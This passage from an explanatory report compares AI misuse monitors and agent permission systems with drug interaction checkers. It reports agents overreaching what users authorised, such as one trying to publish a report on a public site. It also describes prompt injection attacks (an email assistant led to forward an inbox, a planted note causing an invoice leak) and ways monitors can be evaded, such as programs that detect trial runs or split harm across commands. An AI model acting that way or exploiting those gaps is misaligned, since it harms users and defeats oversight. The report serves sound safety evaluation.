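| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 67.2% |
| MiShield-8B, trained for this task | 92.0% | 90.2% |

The moderation service is built for single images, so the researchers had to join each set into one image. Joining the images also cut GPT-5.4's catch rate from 75.6% to 58.5%.

Among the three general models, those that caught more harmful sets cleared fewer harmless ones. The researchers conclude that Claude tends to flag too much as unsafe, but their other figures imply that it flagged only about 47 of the 94 harmless sets it failed to clear. It probably gave no usable verdict on the rest.

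The comparison has two further weaknesses. When GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude all agreed on a set's label while the dataset was being built, that label was used, so the labels favour those models. The harmless sets also weren't matched to the harmful ones. Image generators made most of the harmful sets, so MiShield may have learned to recognise differences in style as well as danger.

A developer can also trade needless refusals for unsafe answers, or the reverse, by changing the model's instructions. When Palaskar and colleagues told the older Gemini 1.5 to be harmless, it refused 90.8% of unsafe requests but also 62.4% of borderline ones that deserved an answer. When they told it to be helpful, it refused 10.4% of the borderline requests but only 53.9% of the unsafe ones. A hospital makes the same kind of trade when it changes the severity threshold for its drug interaction alerts.

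### Monitoring a sequence of requests

An AI agent's work can run to dozens of messages, so a monitor has to decide both whether and when to step in. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests this with about 6,200 transcripts. In some, a user's requests look harmless one at a time but together serve a harmful goal. In others, the harm comes from prompt injection, in which the agent follows a malicious instruction in text it reads while working, such as an email.

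The researchers describe a monitor by which part of the transcript it receives, how often it gives a score, and what it judges. The monitors in the main comparison rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and flag a transcript the first time the score reaches a threshold. The threshold must be set so that they flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

A flag counts as timely if it falls within a "harm window". The window opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it takes the action that achieves the harmful goal. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email, and at message 68 it sends stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 might interrupt innocent work, and a flag at message 71 would come too late to stop the theft.

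The harmless transcripts include 583 ordinary series of harmless requests and 947 transcripts in which the agent reads a malicious instruction but ignores it and finishes the user's task. Another 1,644 copy a harmful transcript up to a certain point, after which the agent refuses to go on. These copies act as matched controls for sequences, because only the agent's response changes.

All the monitors in the table used the same open model, Gemma 4. The percentages are shares of harmful transcripts. The best threshold for timely flags may differ from the best one for catching harm at any point.

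| What the monitor receives and judges | Series of requests: flagged | Flagged in time | Prompt injection: flagged | Flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message; the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole transcript so far; the intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | – |
| Whole transcript so far; the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes picked from the transcript so far | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

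Giving the monitor the earlier messages raised detection for series of requests from 78% to 94%. A rate of 78% is surprisingly high for a monitor that sees one message at a time, which suggests that the agent's later actions often look harmful even without the history. The benchmark is therefore easier than a test in which every step looks harmless.

The second monitor failed on prompt injection because it flagged transcripts based on the malicious instruction, which appears in both the harmful and harmless ones, rather than on how the agent responded to it. Even at its strictest threshold, it flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts. It might have looked excellent if the test had not included transcripts in which the agent ignored the instruction.

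Nearly all the badly timed flags on series of requests came too early. The scores may overstate this failure. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found only one where the transcript so far had no harmful content. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as timely raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points. Still, someone who acts on an early flag is acting on a guess, like a doctor warned about warfarin before anyone has ordered the antibiotic.

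Refusals were harder for the monitors to classify correctly. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did no harm. Whether they are false alarms depends on the monitor's purpose, though, because a company might still want to know that somebody had made the request.

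The 10% limit allows many false alarms. If one transcript in 1,000 were harmful, and a monitor caught 94% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, about one in 107 of its flags would be correct. Clinicians have overridden around 90% of alerts from drug checkers with far better predictive values.

Some of the timing results are also optimistic, because the researchers chose thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. Choosing them on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's timely share for series of requests by about 12 points on average.

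### Rules about combined permissions

A developer can also prevent some combinations instead of trying to detect them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input, such as email from strangers.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

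Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" covers three abilities of an AI agent: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing data or communicating externally. Each is acceptable alone, and many useful agents need two. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, through a person's approval or another reliable check. In Meta's example, a malicious message tells an email assistant to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, has no access to the real inbox, or can send mail only to trusted people or after a person has checked the draft.

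The rule builds on the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, which Simon Willison (2025) described a few months earlier in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

Like the rule for CYP3A inhibitors, the permission rule replaces a huge table of combinations with a few labels for each item. A company with 50 software tools has 19,600 possible sets of three, but needs only 150 yes-or-no labels, three for each tool. As with drugs, one wrong label makes the check unreliable for every combination that depends on it, but the permission rule covers three-way hazards directly.

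A drug interaction rule predicts what will probably happen in the body, while a permission rule limits what the agent can do. An assistant that has no way to send anything out can't leak the inbox, even if a malicious email has fooled it completely. This protection doesn't depend on a monitor's accuracy. The drawback is that every assistant that reads and answers strangers' email needs supervision under the rule, even though nearly all of those emails are harmless.

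Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then switch to private data, provided that it loses the ability to communicate and can't switch back. An agent may also start a new session with its memory cleared. This separation resembles the four-week gap between brivudine and fluorouracil, and either can fail if effects of the first step persist into the second. If the agent saved a note from a malicious page, it may treat the note as trusted in the next session, so the "untrustworthy" label has to stay with the note.

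Meta's original diagram of the rule labeled every combination of two properties as safe. Willison, who discussed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), objected that an agent with untrustworthy input and the ability to change things can do damage without any private data. One of the rule's creators accepted his point about the label, which Meta changed to "lower risk", but added that the second property covers all sensitive systems, so an agent without it can't alter anything important.

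This defense of the rule works only if someone correctly decides which systems are sensitive. Meta also presents the rule as a supplement to other security measures and warns that users may approve requests without checking them.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug checker works from a list of a few thousand ingredients, and a new one is added only after years of testing, but nobody can list all the requests, pictures and actions that an AI system might encounter. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can know every harmful goal in advance either, so any list of them is incomplete and a benchmark score probably overstates real safety.

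Drugs also don't adapt to interaction alerts, but people who want to misuse an AI system can change their behaviour once they learn what it flags. Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score on their benchmark is not evidence of resistance to a determined adversary. A monitor's measured sensitivity may therefore fall after release even if nobody changes the software.

An AI monitor doesn't see some of the information that determines whether a request is dangerous. A student and someone planning to hurt people can ask about mixing chemicals in identical words. A patient's medication list often has gaps too, but a pharmacist knows what should be on it and can ask, while the monitor has no comparable list of a stranger's intentions.

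A fuller record would help in both settings, but the privacy problem is much harder for AI. Most patients have good reason to want their doctor to know every drug they take. A monitor that linked a person's requests over months and across services might catch more harmful combinations, but it would keep a detailed history of what millions of innocent people had asked. Pramod and colleagues describe even monitoring single transcripts as a form of surveillance. With so many false alarms, most people flagged for review would have done nothing wrong.

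Finally, the correct labels are less certain for AI monitors than for drug interaction checkers. Publishers disagree about drug interactions, but a blood test can show whether warfarin is slowing a patient's clotting too much, while no measurement can show that a meme is hateful. Facebook's annotators reached only moderate agreement (kappa 0.68), despite four hours of training and a written definition. In the sequence benchmark, AI models marked where the harm began, and two of them chose the same message in 67.5% of the 40 transcripts that both examined. A monitor that disagrees with such labels may be wrong, or may have made an equally reasonable judgement.

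### Where AI has the advantage

A table of drug pairs is limited to its rows and filters, but a language model can use any information in its input. It can use the surrounding messages to work out that an agent is deleting test files rather than a customer's records. It can also compare similar cases. Barrios and Barrios judged each scene against the average risk score of other scenes shown with the same question, instead of using one cut-off for all scenes. This raised average accuracy across 14 open models by 6.8 percentage points compared with the same method on shuffled groups. The method needed both safe and unsafe scenes in each group, which isn't guaranteed when a monitor is in use.

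Developers can also replay cases, which doctors can't do with patients. They can change one message in a recorded transcript and run the monitor again. If the change removes both the harmful combination and the warning, that is strong evidence that the monitor was responding to the combination.

Pramod and colleagues also stored the suspicion score for every message, so other researchers can test a new threshold on thousands of transcripts without running the models again. The Johns Hopkins hospital that switched off its intermediate alerts had to wait five months to see how clinicians responded. With stored scores, a company could estimate in minutes how many past harmful transcripts a similar change would have missed, but only for harms that someone had already found and labelled.

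## Human approval of AI agents' actions

Meta's Rule of Two requires a person's approval when an agent needs all three risky abilities. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, already ask for approval many times a day by showing a command that the user allows or denies. Records of these decisions are the closest AI counterpart to hospitals' override data. However, a drug checker interrupts only when it finds a match in its table, while a basic permission prompt can appear for almost any command, dangerous or not.

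### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The company suggests that many users approve commands by reflex.

The 97% approval rate can't by itself establish that users approve requests without checking them, for the same reason that clinicians' override rates can't. Most of the commands are probably harmless, such as running a test. If 1% deserved refusal, a careful user would approve 99%. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send its requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that this reviewer approves about 99% of them. Software doesn't get tired, so a high approval rate is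 compatible with checking every request.

The 39% is evidence that users read some of what Claude Code shows them. But a safe plan may still not be what the user wants, and once the user has accepted a plan, there is less to disagree about in the commands that carry it out. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't measure lost attention.

The 97% also leaves out users who have stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips prompts. About half of command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules cover any Python program, which can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with users' review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the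 prompt was uninformative.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, users could have a high overall approval rate and still carefully review the requests that matter most. But people tend to overestimate their own diligence, so a test with a known right answer is much better evidence.

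### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic ran a test similar in principle to the simulated orders that hospitals use. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it was harmless.

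The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated classifier, a language model that judges whether an action should run, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts also show how far their mistakes overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Having them check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

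Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the decline that Ray's group proposed as a measure of alert fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at random. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50, they would make the decline look steeper. Fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

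The testers may have had little reason to care, since they worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at stake and could reasonably have assumed that any damage would be temporary. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result doesn't show whether a few people are consistently vigilant or many are occasionally vigilant. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for these sessions, and it had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier works. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers would protect their own systems, although the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large.

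People did much better in two independent experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve or deny every action denied about 60% of these overreaching ones. The prompts described each action, such as reading recent bank transactions, in plain language, and there were too few prompts to tire participants. Some approvals may also have been deliberate, since 88% of this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people wouldn't mind.

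In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and refused 8% of the harmless ones, while Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of all prompts. The volunteers, who saw an unsafe request half the time, were probably more suspicious than developers who may not see one for weeks.

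### An automated reviewer in stages

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described how software can replace most of these prompts:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review. So do commands that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect them later with version control.
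3. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the model examines it again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

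The slower second check reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On a separate set of "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, a prevalence of 0.1%. On average, the results would be:

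| Per 10,000 actions | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

The second stage prevents about 800 needless blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. If 100 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would let through about ten more, and 68% of its blocks would be correct.

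A needless block usually only makes the agent retry, which is much less disruptive than interrupting a doctor. That is a reason to accept more false alarms from this classifier than from a drug checker. But false alarms count toward the 20-block limit, after which the user has to answer prompts again. A session of entirely harmless actions would reach that limit after about 235 actions with the fast filter alone, or about 5,000 with both stages.

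The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which the classifier missed, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangers that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

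An independent test of this weakness found far more misses. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's system, called auto mode, on 128 requests that left the target, scope or risk of the task unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ordinary requests are presumably clearer than these, so the result doesn't contradict the 17%, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. But the miss rate depends so heavily on the test cases that no single figure describes such a system.

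Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the tasks may have differed between the two modes. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

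By November 2026, auto mode was nevertheless the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an AI reviewer over which users had little or no control.

### The same command can be safe or harmful

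Uploading a company's private code to its own private repository is routine, but uploading the same code to a public one leaks it. Uploading code that is already public is harmless in either place. A reviewer therefore has to know both what the data is and where it is going. Claude Code's classifier now receives information about whether the destination is public, private or trusted. It once blocked an agent inside Anthropic that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive.

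Extra context of this kind seems to help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the project and its repository. The classifier's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of these attacks with Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on a set that Anthropic never saw.

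Sometimes the missing fact comes from several steps earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and recipient are allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

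Their experiment compared four prompts, each with 20 people:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

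Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Organising it better may also have reduced unsafe approvals. After adjustment, the difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 percentage points in that direction, but the interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, both prompts led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30. The fullest prompt took people 33 seconds to answer, compared with 16 for the shortest, which adds 28 minutes a day for a developer who gets 100 prompts.

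Hossain's team also tested a software monitor that records which files the agent made from which others. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It caught 48 without the links between files, and only 16 without a running record of earlier steps.

Files in the project can also make an ordinary command dangerous. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project defines what it does and could make it delete the source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each with a "safe twin" in which the same request and command ran a harmless program. Without an approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under Claude Code's auto mode.

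This blind spot exists partly because Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the contents of files the agent reads, a restriction meant to keep malicious text in those files from influencing it. Wu's team instead ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the reviewer a short report of what had changed. Inside Claude Code, this cut the harm to 6.9% and blocked only 2.0% of the safe twins. In a separate comparison, the same reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without the report and 1.0% with it.

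The team ran auto mode with other companies' models, so Anthropic's own classifier might do better than 62.7%. Data that leaves the isolated copy during a trial run can't be recalled, so the team disconnected the copy from the network. A malicious program could also detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it ended, or spread the damage across several commands that each look harmless.

Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a simpler remedy at Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool. Cursor's classifier can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous ones it misses. People asked to approve an action often see less than the classifier can. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according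 to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

### Returning the decision to a person

These systems still refer some decisions to the user. In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval under the old system. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

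Asking less often may make people more careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that sending more decisions to a reviewer who is getting tired can make an agent less safe, though this result comes from a model, not an experiment on people. Anthropic's figures illustrate how this could happen. A tired user who sees every dangerous command might catch 5% of them. If a filter passed on only 89% of the dangerous commands but removed enough prompts to keep the user's catch rate at 17%, the user would catch about 15% of all the dangerous commands, which is three times as many but still far too few to rely on.

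Yan's experiment tested this handover directly. In one group, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users still approved those seven 46% of the time. Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on each action individually, and Yan could not determine why.

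Those prompts described the action neutrally. A prompt that also explained why the software had objected might work better, but Yan didn't test one.

Anthropic does not let users approve some combinations in auto mode. It instructs the classifier never to approve sending private code or passwords outside the company, even if the user agrees. Users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves, much as doctors in the Philadelphia trial had to phone the pharmacy. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves, which is sensible only if they review them far more carefully than the testers did.
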